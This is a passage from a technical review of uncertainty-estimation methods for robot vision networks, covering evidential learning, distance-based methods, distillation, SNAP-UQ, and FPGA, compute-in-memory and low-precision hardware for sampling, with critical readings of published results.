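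The variance head did badly on the aerial photographs. Only 24% of the inaccurate pixels had an uncertainty above the image's median, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The study attributes this to large distances inflating the loss. That can't fully explain the result, because multiplying every distance by 1,000 only adds a constant to the loss and leaves the best relative variances unchanged. The large numbers probably made the network harder to train. If so, rescaling the distances first, as the study recommends, should help. No other method ranked these pixels well either, and the highest correlation with the error was 0.13.

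These scores test only the ranking, so they are consistent with the poor NLL of 4.10 that Sudhakar and colleagues' variance head had in unfamiliar rooms, where its predicted variances were far too small. The head predicts the error that similar pixels had in training, and the loss does not determine its output for pixels unlike any in the training set. Even in familiar rooms the variance can be too low, because a network usually makes smaller errors on its training images than on new ones. The correction factor described earlier can fix this underestimate in familiar rooms, but it can't make the variance rise in fog.

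### Evidential networks

An evidential classifier tries to report how much it knows as well as what it predicts. For each of C classes it outputs an amount of evidence e_c, which is zero or more. These amounts set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities:

α_c = e_c + 1 and S = Σ α_c

probability of class c = α_c / S

uncertainty u = C / S

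The distribution narrows as the total evidence increases. The next table applies the formulas to a robot judging whether a path is clear or blocked.

| Evidence for clear, blocked | Probability of clear | u |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 49, 49 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 8, 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 89, 9 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

An ordinary softmax would give 0.5 in both of the first two rows. The evidential network can distinguish an image for which it has no evidence from one with strong evidence split evenly between two classes. In principle, it separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in one pass, which otherwise requires several samples.

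In their segmentation benchmark, Landgraf and colleagues trained an evidential network with the loss

Σ [(y_c − p_c)² + p_c(1 − p_c) / (S + 1)]

where p_c is the predicted probability and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They added a penalty for evidence in favour of wrong classes. One pass took 73 milliseconds, compared with 59 for the plain network and 656 for MC dropout.

The evidential network did poorly on street scenes. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.97% in clear weather, compared with 0.95% for the plain network, and rose to 12.2% in rain and 14.3% in fog. Only 51% of the pixels it labelled wrongly in clear weather had an uncertainty above the image's median, which is hardly better than chance. Its labels were also less accurate, with an average overlap between predicted and true regions of 70.8%, compared with 76.6% for the plain network. On indoor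 photographs its ECE was 7.1%, compared with the plain network's 16.8%, but it again labelled the pixels less accurately.

This may not be a fair test of evidential learning in general. Landgraf and colleagues had to give the network separate heads for labels and evidence, because accuracy collapsed when one head produced both. They also scored every method by the entropy of its class probabilities, so the flagging test did not use u, the quantity meant to set evidential networks apart.

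In Sudhakar and colleagues' tests of depth estimation in unfamiliar rooms, the evidential network had a somewhat better NLL (3.51) than the variance head (4.10) or ten passes of MC dropout (3.87), but all three are within the margins of error of one another. On this network, the evidential output did as well as MC dropout while adding only 30 millijoules per image, compared with 1,854 for dropout. The deep ensemble did much better than all three, with an NLL of 1.33.

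### Does the evidence measure knowledge?

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that ordinary training cannot teach a network how uncertain it should be. A classifier can learn probabilities from labels because the labels are samples from those probabilities. It would need samples of the probabilities themselves to learn a distribution over them in the same way, but no dataset contains such samples because the true probability for an image is a single fixed number.

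The loss above shows the problem. Suppose the training set contains ten nearly identical images of a path, which was clear in seven of them. If the network gives "clear" a probability of 0.7, its average loss on these images before the penalty is

0.42 + 0.42 / (S + 1)

Counting the images as evidence would give S = 12, but a larger S always lowers the loss, so training pushes the evidence towards infinity. The same would happen with 7,000 clear paths out of 10,000, because the formula does not contain the number of images. In Bengs and colleagues' coin-toss version of this example, the learner ends up fully certain however few tosses it is trained on.

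Penalties prevent this collapse, but then the penalty decides how much uncertainty remains. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what several common evidential losses aim for. If λ is the weight of a penalty that pulls the output towards zero evidence, the best possible output for a familiar image is

α_c = 1 + p_c / λ

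With two classes and λ = 0.01, S is 102 and u is 0.02, whether the network has seen ten such images or ten thousand. Counting the images would give a u of 0.17 for ten and 0.0002 for ten thousand. The correct λ in this example would be one divided by the number of images. A real network would need the number of training images that resemble the current one, but these losses do not include that number.

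Experiments agreed with the theorem. When Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on growing amounts of data, accuracy rose but epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. Aleatoric uncertainty changed with the training setting λ, although noise in the data should not depend on it. They also report an error in Bengs and colleagues' proofs, which treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated at one point as zero when it should be minus infinity. Shen and colleagues' own theorem leads to much the same practical conclusion.

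In a second paper, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that no loss seems to reward an honest distribution over probabilities in the way that NLL rewards honest probabilities. Learning such a distribution needs a prior, which then influences the answer. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting uncertainty measures as relative rather than absolute.

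Defenders of evidential learning mostly accept this and argue that a relative measure is still useful. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to clicks on search results, concedes that its training does not in theory converge on the right distribution. It treats the output as a practical proxy and uses an entropy penalty and early stopping to prevent collapse. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives an evidential loss from variational inference, proves a bound on the error for new data, and reports better results than earlier evidential methods. But a variational derivation does not by itself answer the objection, because Shen and colleagues showed that another loss derived from variational inference has a fixed target.

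Shen and colleagues think that evidential networks can detect unfamiliar inputs. Training makes S large on familiar images, and S may then be smaller on unfamiliar ones. Established detectors use the sum of a classifier's exponentiated scores in much the same way. On CIFAR-10, detection improved as λ became smaller, so the best detectors were trained towards the most extreme amounts of evidence. A robot could compare such a score with a threshold chosen on test images, but it should not treat u = 0.02 as the knowledge gained from a hundred observations.

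### Distance from the training data

Variance heads and evidential networks learn to predict uncertainty from the image, but training does not determine what they predict for images far from the training data. Distance-based methods, three of which are widely known, instead calculate how far an image's features lie from those of the training data.

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in 2020, stores a centre for each class. If we leave out the matrix it learns for each class, the score for a class is exp(−d² / 2ℓ²), where d is the distance from the image's features to the centre and ℓ is a length the designer chooses. With ℓ = 1, an image at a distance of 0.5 scores 0.88 and one at a distance of 3 scores 0.01. An image far from every centre gets a low score for all classes, which a softmax cannot produce because its outputs must add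 up to one.

SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), from Liu and colleagues in the same year, changes the last layer. It converts the features h into many cosines, cos(w·h + b), with w and b drawn at random and then fixed, and applies a last-layer Laplace approximation to these cosines. With ordinary features, the epistemic variance hᵀΣh can be high just because the features are large. The cosines never exceed one, so the variance depends on whether the training images produced a similar pattern of cosines. For an image whose features are far from those of all the training images, the variance tends to return to the level set by the prior.

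Mukhoti and colleagues' DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) keeps the ordinary softmax. After training, an engineer runs the training images through the network once and fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. If a new image's features have low density under all the Gaussians, the epistemic uncertainty is high. The softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty.

All three methods fail if the backbone gives unfamiliar images the same features as familiar ones, as in the earlier example of a fog bank and a pale wall. Researchers call this feature collapse. To prevent it, designers try to make the backbone preserve distances, so that for any two images x and x′

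L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

The lower limit keeps the features of different images apart, and the upper limit stops tiny changes in the image from causing large changes in the features. DUQ encourages both with a penalty on how steeply its scores change with the input. SNGP and DDU use residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x, and limit how much g can stretch distances. If g stretches distances by at most a factor c below 1, each block multiplies them by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c.

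This guarantee is weak in a deep network. With c = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size. A smaller c strengthens the guarantee but restricts what the network can learn. Designers often allow c to exceed 1, which removes the lower limit. A network also cannot preserve every distance when it reduces a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, to a few hundred features.

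The pixel-by-pixel distance between two images is a poor guide to danger. A small turn of the camera changes nearly every pixel, while a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 20 high covers only 0.4% of the image. A constraint that perfectly preserved pixel distances would make the turn look much more unusual than the pedestrian.

The distance calculation takes little time when the robot needs one answer per image. With 512 features, ten classes and a full covariance matrix for each class, DDU needs about 2.6 million multiplications, far fewer than a typical image network needs. When the robot has to label every pixel, the same calculation takes about 16 billion multiplications with 128 features, 19 classes and 224 × 224 pixels. Ignoring correlations between features reduces this to about 120 million.

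Simpler versions fit on a microcontroller. Lamaakal and colleagues tested a method that stores the average features of each class at two layers, with a single variance for each feature. For ten classes and 256 features per layer, it needed about 5 kilobytes of memory and typically took less than 2 milliseconds. Its memory use grows with the number of classes, so 200 classes would need about 100 kilobytes.

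Sudhakar and colleagues say that single-pass methods, including distance-aware layers, are typically less robust than ensembles when the data change, and cite a comparison by Postels and colleagues. Shen and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. The researchers tested evidential networks that estimate the density of the features, which should have kept the evidence low on unfamiliar images. These networks had no clear advantage over simpler evidential networks, and density models could perform badly even with a moderate number of features. DDU's Gaussians are simpler than the density models in those networks, but estimating density in many dimensions is difficult for both.

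### Training one network to imitate an ensemble

Distillation moves the most demanding computation from the robot to the training stage. Engineers train an ensemble, the teacher, and record its outputs on a set of images. They then train a single network, the student, to reproduce the average and spread of the ensemble's predictions. DUDES, which Landgraf, Wursthorn and colleagues published in 2024, does this for image segmentation, with an extra output trained to predict the ensemble's uncertainty at each pixel. The robot runs only the student, so the method needs about as much computation at run time as a variance head.

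Distillation also avoids Bengs and colleagues' objection. If five networks give "clear" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.85 for one image, the student has five sampled probabilities to learn from. It can output a Dirichlet distribution and train by minimising

−Σ_i Σ_j ln q(p_ij | x_i)

where p_ij is the j-th teacher network's prediction for image x_i, and q is the density that the student's Dirichlet distribution gives it. The target is now a real spread, and it can narrow as the teacher sees more data.

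Shen and colleagues tested three kinds of teacher: an ordinary ensemble, a dropout network, and a set of networks trained on different random subsets of the data. The students of the ordinary ensemble and of the subset-trained networks detected unfamiliar images and wrong answers better than the other evidential methods did. The gap was widest on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 classes. With the subset-trained teachers, the student's epistemic uncertainty also fell as the training set grew. This approach requires training all of the teacher networks.

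But the student learns the teacher's spread only on the images that engineers run through the teacher, which in these experiments were the training images. The members of a real ensemble each process a foggy image and may disagree about it. The student is a single network, so it can only extrapolate from the disagreement it learned on clear images, which was probably small because the teacher's networks had all learned to fit the same labels. A student could therefore match its teacher closely on a test set of clear images and still underestimate the teacher's spread on foggy ones.

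Shen and colleagues' student networks detected house numbers, clothes and distorted photographs as unfamiliar, so extrapolation can work. But these images were either very different from the training images or altered versions of them, and the results may not carry over to a robot's gradually changing surroundings. Engineers can reduce the risk by training the student on the teacher's outputs for more kinds of image, which need no labels. Footage from the robot's own drives, including foggy ones, would work if the teacher's networks disagree on it. If they are all confidently wrong, the student will learn to be as well.

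### Predicting each layer from the one before

Lamaakal and colleagues designed SNAP-UQ for microcontrollers. It checks whether an image passes through the network in the usual way. At two chosen layers, one in the middle of the network and one near the end, a small predictor takes a summary of the previous activations and estimates the mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of each activation a_i in the next. The network then computes the real activations as usual, and the surprise at that layer is

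e = (1/d) Σ [(a_i − μ_i) / σ_i]²

where d is the number of activations. The full score is a weighted average of e over the chosen layers.

Suppose a layer has two activations. The predictor predicts 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first, and 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the second. If the real values are 3.0 and 1.1, the squared terms are 4 and 0.25, and their average, e, is about 2.1. If the predictors fit well, e should average about 1 on familiar images.

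The predictors learn from the network's own activations, so they can be trained without labels. Lamaakal and colleagues combine the surprise with the classifier's confidence to get a final score between 0 and 1. The formula has three parameters, which they normally fit on labelled examples that include distorted or unfamiliar inputs.

For a layer with 256 activations and a summary of 64 numbers, the predictor has about 33,000 weights, or 33 kilobytes at 8 bits each. This excludes the weights that compute the summary. Lamaakal and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 2% for typical small networks. A 256-entry lookup table replaces exponentials, which are slow on these chips.

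The measured times are harder to believe. On the smaller microcontroller, the photograph classifier took 178 milliseconds with SNAP-UQ and 260 without it. On the larger one, it took 83 with and 95 without. The extra work of SNAP-UQ can't make a network faster. According to a note under the results, the SNAP-UQ version merged operations in a way that the plain version may not have, which could explain the difference. The method does fit on the smaller chip, where it used 158 kilobytes of program memory, but we can't tell from these results how much time it adds.

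To test the warnings, Lamaakal and colleagues built streams of 2,000 clean inputs followed by 1,000 at each of five levels of distortion, with short bursts of unfamiliar inputs in between. The task was to detect when accuracy over the last 100 inputs had dropped. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, and the delay is the median number of inputs before the first alarm.

| Method | Digits: score, delay | Speech: score, delay |
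|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.54, 42 | 0.52, 67 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.56, 35 | 0.58, 57 |
| Early-exit ensemble | 0.63, 31 | 0.59, 55 |
| SNAP-UQ | 0.66, 24 | 0.65, 41 |

SNAP-UQ did best. Its scores are close to the 0.66 and 0.63 that *TCUQ* reports for its method on similar streams, and SNAP-UQ doesn't need to store a history of outputs. The delays are still long for a moving robot. At ten images per second, a delay of 24 images lasts 2.4 seconds, which is quick enough for noticing a dirty lens or gathering fog but much too slow for reacting to an obstacle.

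On single CIFAR-10 photographs, the chance that a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty than a right one was 87% with SNAP-UQ, 84% with the plain network and 87% with MC dropout. For telling house numbers from familiar photographs, the figures were 94%, 88% and 89%. The corresponding speech results look unreliable because each of the seven other methods has exactly the same score for detecting errors as for detecting unfamiliar sounds, which suggests a copying mistake.

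Part of SNAP-UQ's advantage could come from fitting its final formula on distorted examples. In one experiment on distorted CIFAR-10 photographs, the plain network with temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.124. SNAP-UQ had an ECE of 0.108 when fitted only on clean images, and 0.096 when a more flexible formula was fitted on a mixture of clean and distorted ones. The surprise score therefore carried useful information of its own, although the distorted examples may have improved calibration further.

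SNAP-UQ can detect only inputs that disturb the usual relation between layers. If the early layers represent fog as they would a pale wall, the later activations will be as expected and the surprise will be low. A new kind of object made of familiar shapes and textures might also go unnoticed. Lamaakal and colleagues list the choice of layers as a weakness and suggest combining the score with a detector for unfamiliar content. They tested the method only on classifiers, with predictors that use averages over the whole image. A depth network would need a version that preserves information about position.

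### What each method requires

The methods differ less in their running time than in what an engineer must do before the robot leaves the workshop.

| Method | Training | Unfamiliar examples | Changes to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance head | Fine-tuning with a new loss | None | One more output |
| Evidential | Training with a new loss and a penalty | Some versions only | New outputs, sometimes a separate head |
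| DUQ and SNGP | Training with a distance constraint | None | Constrained backbone, new last layer |
| DDU | Training with a distance constraint, then fitting Gaussians | None | Constrained backbone |
| Distillation | Training an ensemble and then a student | Useful, without labels | One or more extra outputs |
| SNAP-UQ | Training small predictors | Usually, with labels, for the final formula | Predictors attached to inner layers |

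Some evidential methods train the network on unfamiliar examples so that it learns to report little evidence for them. Shen and colleagues found no clear benefit from this on real photographs, and the results depended heavily on the choice of network. The examples may also represent only one kind of unfamiliarity. For example, training a network to report little evidence for pictures of clothes teaches it nothing specific about fog.

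Even methods trained without unfamiliar examples need a threshold before a robot can act on their scores. An engineer can use familiar images alone to set the threshold so that 5% of them trigger a warning, but must test on foggy images to find out what share of those will trigger one.

If engineers cannot retrain the network, they can still fit Gaussians to its features or train SNAP-UQ's predictors, because neither changes the network's weights. Gaussians fitted without the distance constraint are not protected against feature collapse. Both methods also need the network's inner activations, which a camera with a built-in accelerator may not expose unless engineers recompile the network with those layers as outputs. A variance head is the easiest of these methods to put on a small robot because its result is an ordinary output. For a robot that will meet unfamiliar surroundings, distillation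 with varied unlabelled footage looks more promising, provided the designers have the resources to train the ensemble.

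## Chips designed to make sampling cheap

Several groups have tried to build hardware that samples efficiently, although the sixth premise of the case against sampling is that this can't be done. On a GPU, ordinary software computes units that it then drops, and it often reruns the layers before the first dropout layer even though their output is the same for every sample. A purpose-built circuit can generate the dropout mask beside the multipliers, skip the dropped units, keep the shared results on the chip and give each sample its own multipliers.

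Most of these designs use FPGAs, which let engineers try out a circuit without manufacturing a new chip. The results below come from working boards, design tools that estimate a circuit's speed and power, or simulations of chips that nobody has made, and none come from a robot in use.

### Random masks and stored results

A linear-feedback shift register, a row of one-bit memory cells, is a simple source of random masks. At each clock tick, the bits move along one cell, the last bit becomes the output, and the circuit combines a few of the bits to fill the first cell. The output looks random but repeats after at most 2ⁿ − 1 bits, where n is the number of cells. Each output bit is 1 about half of the time. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so feeding it the outputs of two registers gives a 1 about a quarter of the time.

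In *High-Performance FPGA-based Accelerator for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Fan, Ferianc and colleagues (2021) used such registers on an Intel Arria 10, a large FPGA. The registers' output would take about 1,500 years to repeat. The chip uses one random bit to keep or drop a whole channel, so it needs few random bits. It still computes the dropped channels before replacing them with zeros, so dropping them saves no multiplications.

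The large speedup came from storing results that all the samples share. The team ran a ResNet-18 with narrowed layers on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With dropout only in the last layer, 100 samples took 45 milliseconds when the chip repeated the whole network and 1.2 milliseconds when it stored the last layer's input. Any processor can save computation this way, as Rock and colleagues did on a Jetson Nano. The speedup shrinks as more layers use dropout. With dropout in the last two-thirds of the layers, storing the shared results cut the time for 50 samples only from 22.5 to 18.9 milliseconds.

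The paper estimates that a desktop graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Super, would take 7.1 milliseconds for the 100 last-layer samples. The team's software could not run 8-bit networks on the card, so they measured the time at ordinary precision and divided it by four. They also used a batch size of one. By their figures, each extra sample added about 0.06 milliseconds on the card. The last layer is tiny, so most of that time was probably the overhead of starting a new calculation, and running all 100 last-layer samples as one batch would have avoided most of it. On LeNet-5, a much smaller network that reads handwritten digits, the FPGA took 13.7 milliseconds, compared with an estimated 5.8 for the card.

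Fan and colleagues also found that the number of random layers mattered more for calibration than the number of samples. With dropout in the last layer, the expected calibration error (ECE) of ResNet-18 was 4.85% with three samples and 4.74% with eight. With dropout in two-thirds of the layers, three samples gave an ECE of 1.08% and took 1.2 milliseconds, but accuracy fell from 92.8% to 90.0%. The board drew 45 watts, more than a Jetson AGX Orin uses in its 30-watt mode.

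### Several exits and several engines

The next designs combined dropout with early exits, which are extra outputs partway through a network. *When Monte-Carlo Dropout Meets Multi-Exit* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a design with a dropout layer before each exit, so each run of the exits gives one sample per exit. If a network has four exits that together need a tenth as much computation as its main body, eight samples take one run of the main body and two runs of the exits. That is 1.2 times the main body's computation, compared with 8.8 times for running the whole network eight times.

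They tested the idea in software on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table shows the lowest ECE they found for each version.

| Version | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 8.4% | 16.5% |
| Dropout before a single exit | 6.9% | 13.1% |
| Several exits, no dropout | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Several exits with dropout | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the exits, which need no random numbers or repeated passes. Dropout added only a little more, so a designer with limited chip space might reasonably leave it out.

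The hardware can send samples one after another through a single engine, a block of circuits that computes the random layers, or it can give each sample its own engine. *Enhancing Dropout-based Bayesian Neural Networks with Multi-Exit on FPGA* (Chen, Castelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that latency rose linearly with the number of samples on a shared engine and stayed almost flat with separate engines. Separate engines are the clearest exception to the rule that T samples take T times as long, but the chip needs T copies of the engine. This is practical only if the random part of the network is small, as it was in this test, where dropout acted only after the last convolutional layer.

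Chen and colleagues also tried replacing random masks with a fixed set that engineers choose before training, a method called Masksembles. The chip then needs no random number generator, and because engineers know in advance which units each mask drops, they can design the circuit to skip them. Calibration on the ResNet-18 was almost as good as with random masks, with an ECE of 1.6% instead of 1.4%. However, even if a robot stops to allow time for more passes, running more passes than there are masks cannot improve its estimate, because repeating a mask gives the same output.

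Skipping also works with random masks. *Optimizing Convolutional Operation and Dataflow in FPGA Acceleration* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier accelerator that skips the units each mask drops and uses the first pass to predict which other units will output zero in later passes. Together, these techniques made it 2.1 to 8.2 times faster.

The 2023 design runs LeNet-5 with three samples in 0.89 milliseconds on a Kintex FPGA, using about 4 millijoules. A desktop RTX 2080 is faster, at 0.57 milliseconds, but uses 134 millijoules. The FPGA's latency and power are estimates from design tools.

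### Compressed networks and a two-watt chip

Engineers can shrink the network as well as the circuit. In *Trustworthy Deep Learning Acceleration with Customizable Design Flow Automation* (2025), Que, Fan and colleagues used an automatic search to choose how many weights to remove, how wide to make the layers, and where to put dropout. They then designed circuits for two of the resulting versions of LeNet-5. The version with the best calibration had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.55% and an accuracy of 99.1%. The smallest version, with 95% of its weights removed, was seven times faster and used a twelfth of the energy, but its ECE was nearly three times as high, at 1.53%, and it misread almost four times as many digits.

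The trade-off is milder than those two versions suggest. Another version from the same search also had 95% of its weights removed but kept wider layers. It needed less than a tenth of the computation of the best-calibrated version, and had an ECE of 0.82% and an accuracy of 98.1%. In a software test on CIFAR-10, compressing ResNet-18 to a tenth of its computation raised the ECE only from 7.5% to 7.9%, though both values are high.

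Gaussian networks normally need about twice as many multiplications per sample as MC dropout. Wang and colleagues built separate circuits for the means and the variances, which process the same inputs in parallel. On their chip, a small Xilinx Zynq, a Gaussian version of VGG16 took only 17% longer than the ordinary network. An ordinary processor on the same chip generates the Gaussian noise.

| Design | Network | Samples | Latency | Energy | ECE |
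|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arria 10, 2021 | Narrow ResNet-18, small photographs | 3 | 1.2 ms | 54 mJ | 1.08% |
| Kintex, 2023 | LeNet-5, digits | 3 | 0.89 ms | 4.1 mJ | not given |
| Kintex, 2025, best calibrated | LeNet-5, digits | 10 | 0.86 ms | 3.8 mJ | 0.55% |
| Kintex, 2025, smallest | LeNet-5, digits | 10 | 0.12 ms | 0.32 mJ | 1.53% |
| Zynq, 2026 | Gaussian VGG16, small photographs | probably 1 | 56.5 ms | 116 mJ | 7.6% with 10 |

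The 2021 latency figure comes from a working board, and the energy figure is that latency multiplied by the board's power. The power figures for the Kintex and Zynq designs come from design tools.

The paper on the Zynq design does not say whether 56.5 milliseconds covers one sample or ten. Multiplying its latency by its throughput gives 1.33 billion operations per image, which is about what a single Gaussian pass of VGG16 needs at this image size. The figure therefore probably covers one sample, and ten would take about 0.57 seconds and use 1.2 joules. The energy figure is uncertain because another table in the paper lists half the power and more than twice the throughput.

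The network's uncertainty estimates on the Zynq chip were almost as good as on a desktop computer. With ten samples, its ECE was 7.6% on the chip and 6.5% on the desktop. The chance that a house number received a higher uncertainty than a familiar photograph was 89% on the chip and 90% on the desktop. Most of the small loss presumably came from using numbers with fewer bits.

Wang and colleagues report that a desktop RTX 2080 Ti used 65 times as much energy per image as their chip. This comparison favors the chip because it assumes that the graphics card drew 250 watts, about its rated maximum, even though the card was running at 44 billion operations per second, less than 1% of its capacity.

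None of these FPGA studies includes a comparison with an embedded GPU, but a rough one can be made using operations per joule. The Arria 10 design performs about 33 billion operations per joule and the Zynq design about 11 billion. On the Jetson AGX Orin, one pass of Sudhakar and colleagues' larger depth network took about 206 millijoules. The network's ResNet-50 encoder alone needs about 8 billion operations, so the Orin performed at least 40 billion per joule. The Orin is a newer chip and the studies measured energy differently, but these figures are not evidence that the FPGAs use less energy than an embedded GPU for the same work.

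FPGAs may still suit some robots. The Zynq draws about 2 watts in total, which a very small robot can supply more easily than 30. Que, Liu and Yao found that FPGAs can also have steadier timing than GPUs. For LeNet-5, the sixth premise is false, since ten samples take less than a millisecond. But none of these designs has run a depth network. LeNet-5 has only about 60,000 weights, compared with FastDepth's four million, and every network in the table takes images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller.

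### Calculating inside the memory

In an ordinary chip, fetching a weight from memory can take more energy than multiplying it. Compute-in-memory avoids the fetch by multiplying the weight where it is stored. Darabi, Shukla and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Unknown*, propose compute-in-memory for insect-sized drones, some of which weigh less than a gram and can carry only a tiny battery.

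*MC-CIM* (Shukla, Nasrin and colleagues, 2021) describes a chip design for MC dropout. Each memory cell stores one bit of a weight and receives one bit of an input. The cell's output wire loses its charge only if both bits are 1. The circuit then adds up the products in one step by connecting the wires of all the cells in a row, which averages their voltages, and a converter turns the resulting voltage into a number. To drop an input, the chip switches off that input's column.

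Multiplying two 6-bit numbers in this way would take many steps, so the chip replaces the product of a weight w and an input x with

sign(x) · |w| + sign(w) · |x|

For w = 3 and x = −2, this gives −1 instead of −6. A network has to be trained with this operation, so engineers cannot move an existing depth network onto the chip without retraining it.

The random bits come from electrical noise. Two inverters, each feeding its output to the other, start in balance and then fall into one of two states, which the chip reads as 0 or 1. Noise alone should determine the state, but small manufacturing differences favour one of them. In simulations, the probability of a 1 varied between circuits with a standard deviation of 0.35. Shukla and colleagues therefore connect columns of memory cells to both sides. The currents leaking from many cells add noise, while differences between the cells partly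 cancel, which lowered the standard deviation to 0.06.

The design also reuses sums from one mask to the next. In the layer whose four units contribute 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 metres before rescaling, the sum is 1.4 if the first mask drops the 0.6. If the next mask drops the 0.4 instead, the chip adds 0.6 and subtracts 0.4 to get 1.6, without touching the other two units. For 100 masks on a layer with ten inputs and ten outputs, this halved the number of multiplications. But at a dropout rate of 50%, a chip that skipped the dropped inputs would also do half as many. On average, half the inputs stay on at that rate, and half change between two random masks. Reuse helps more at lower rates. At 20%, the chip would on average process only the 32% of inputs that change, rather than the 80% that stay on.

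Engineers can save more computation by choosing the dropout masks in advance and placing similar ones next to each other. Finding the best order is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. In the ten-input example, ordering the masks raised the saving from about 50% to 80%.

Shukla and colleagues simulated a memory array of 16 by 31 cells, using 30 samples and 6-bit numbers. Typical execution would take about 49 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reusing sums, together with the simplified multiplication and a faster converter, reduced this to 32. Ordering the masks reduced it further to 27.8, which is 43% less than typical execution. The masks have to be known in advance to be ordered, so the lowest figure does not involve the random bits from the memory cells.

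Judging by the efficiency the paper reports, the 27.8 picojoules cover only one weighted sum of 31 inputs, computed under 30 different masks. At the same rate, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would use about 0.9 microjoules for 30 samples. That would still be very low, but the estimate leaves out the energy for moving results between layers, combining partial sums and controlling the chip. Storing the layer's million weights at 6 bits each would also take about 12,000 of the paper's arrays.

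Ordering the masks would help much less in a layer with 1,000 inputs. Some of the 100 masks are bound to be similar when there are only ten inputs, but with 1,000 inputs and a dropout rate of 50%, two random masks differ in about 500 places, give or take 16, so no order is much better than any other.

To test whether the uncertainty would be useful, Shukla and colleagues simulated a drone estimating its position from 868 indoor camera images. The correlation between the variance of the samples and the error was 0.31, so the variance accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in error, though they call the correlation high. The result held up reasonably well when they made the random bits less even, which suggests that a dropout chip can use simple, imperfect random number generators. Three years later, Darabi and colleagues reproduced these results, so the evidence still came from simulation.

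### Magnetic memory and light

Magnetic memory stores a bit in the direction of a tiny magnet, which changes the electrical resistance of the cell. Because magnets can flip unpredictably, researchers have proposed using them as a source of randomness. The design in *A Low-Power Bayesian Head Using SOT-MRAM Arrays* (Quintino Palhares, Miquel and colleagues, 2026) instead gets its randomness from shift registers like those on the FPGAs and uses the magnetic cells only as adjustable resistances.

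The design starts from a network whose weights are nearly all +1 or −1, and the network needs no retraining. In the hidden layers, each unit adds up as many as 64 binary products, and the chip then adds or subtracts a random number between 0 and 7. It produces this number by sending a current through a chain of up to 16 magnetic devices, while shift registers bypass some of them at random. The remaining resistance sets the speed of an oscillator, and a counter records its pulses for 15.9 nanoseconds. The chip repeats the process 25 times per image.

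In simulations, rotating CIFAR-10 photographs raised the variance of the predictions and lowered accuracy from 90% to 35%. Discarding high-variance predictions raised accuracy on upright photographs from 90% to 98%. However, the team tuned the size and shape of the noise on rotated images, the same kind of change they used in the test, so the results do not show how the design would respond to fog or an unfamiliar building. The paper also does not report ECE.

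Quintino Palhares and colleagues give the total energy for 25 runs as 454 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule), which is too low to be the energy for an image. Each column of the array draws 19 microwatts, so a single random number takes about 300 femtojoules, and 25 take about 7,500. A whole network needs many columns, and the binary network's own computation uses additional energy. The stated total is close to 24 times the energy of one elementary operation.

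Photonic chips calculate with light. The one in Klein's dissertation uses natural fluctuations in the light as its random numbers, so it needs no separate generator. Analog chips like this one work at low precision because they cannot distinguish very small differences in brightness or voltage. Whether they can produce useful uncertainty estimates depends partly on how much precision a Bayesian neural network can lose.

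### How few bits are enough

Borras, Wu and colleagues tested this in software in *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2026), using a Gaussian network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They trained it on clear and ambiguous digits, then checked whether it gave high aleatoric uncertainty to ambiguous digits and high epistemic uncertainty to pictures of clothes. They reduced the precision of the stored means and standard deviations and of the weights drawn from them. Each detection score in the table is the chance that a target image receives higher uncertainty than a non-target image.

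| Bits | Accuracy | Detecting ambiguous digits | Detecting clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 97.6% | 97.0% | 84.7% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 96.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 94.9% | 74.7% |
| 2 | 10.2% | collapsed | collapsed |

At 3 bits, accuracy had fallen by less than one percentage point, but the network could no longer clearly separate the two kinds of uncertainty, a problem that checking accuracy alone would not have revealed. The exact threshold is uncertain because the scores for clothes were uneven. For example, the score at 3 bits rose to 93.1% when the team shortened only the stored means and standard deviations. Shukla and colleagues' simulations point to a similar limit for MC dropout. Their chip's uncertainty changed little at 4 bits, but at 2 bits it was high even for an upright, readable digit.

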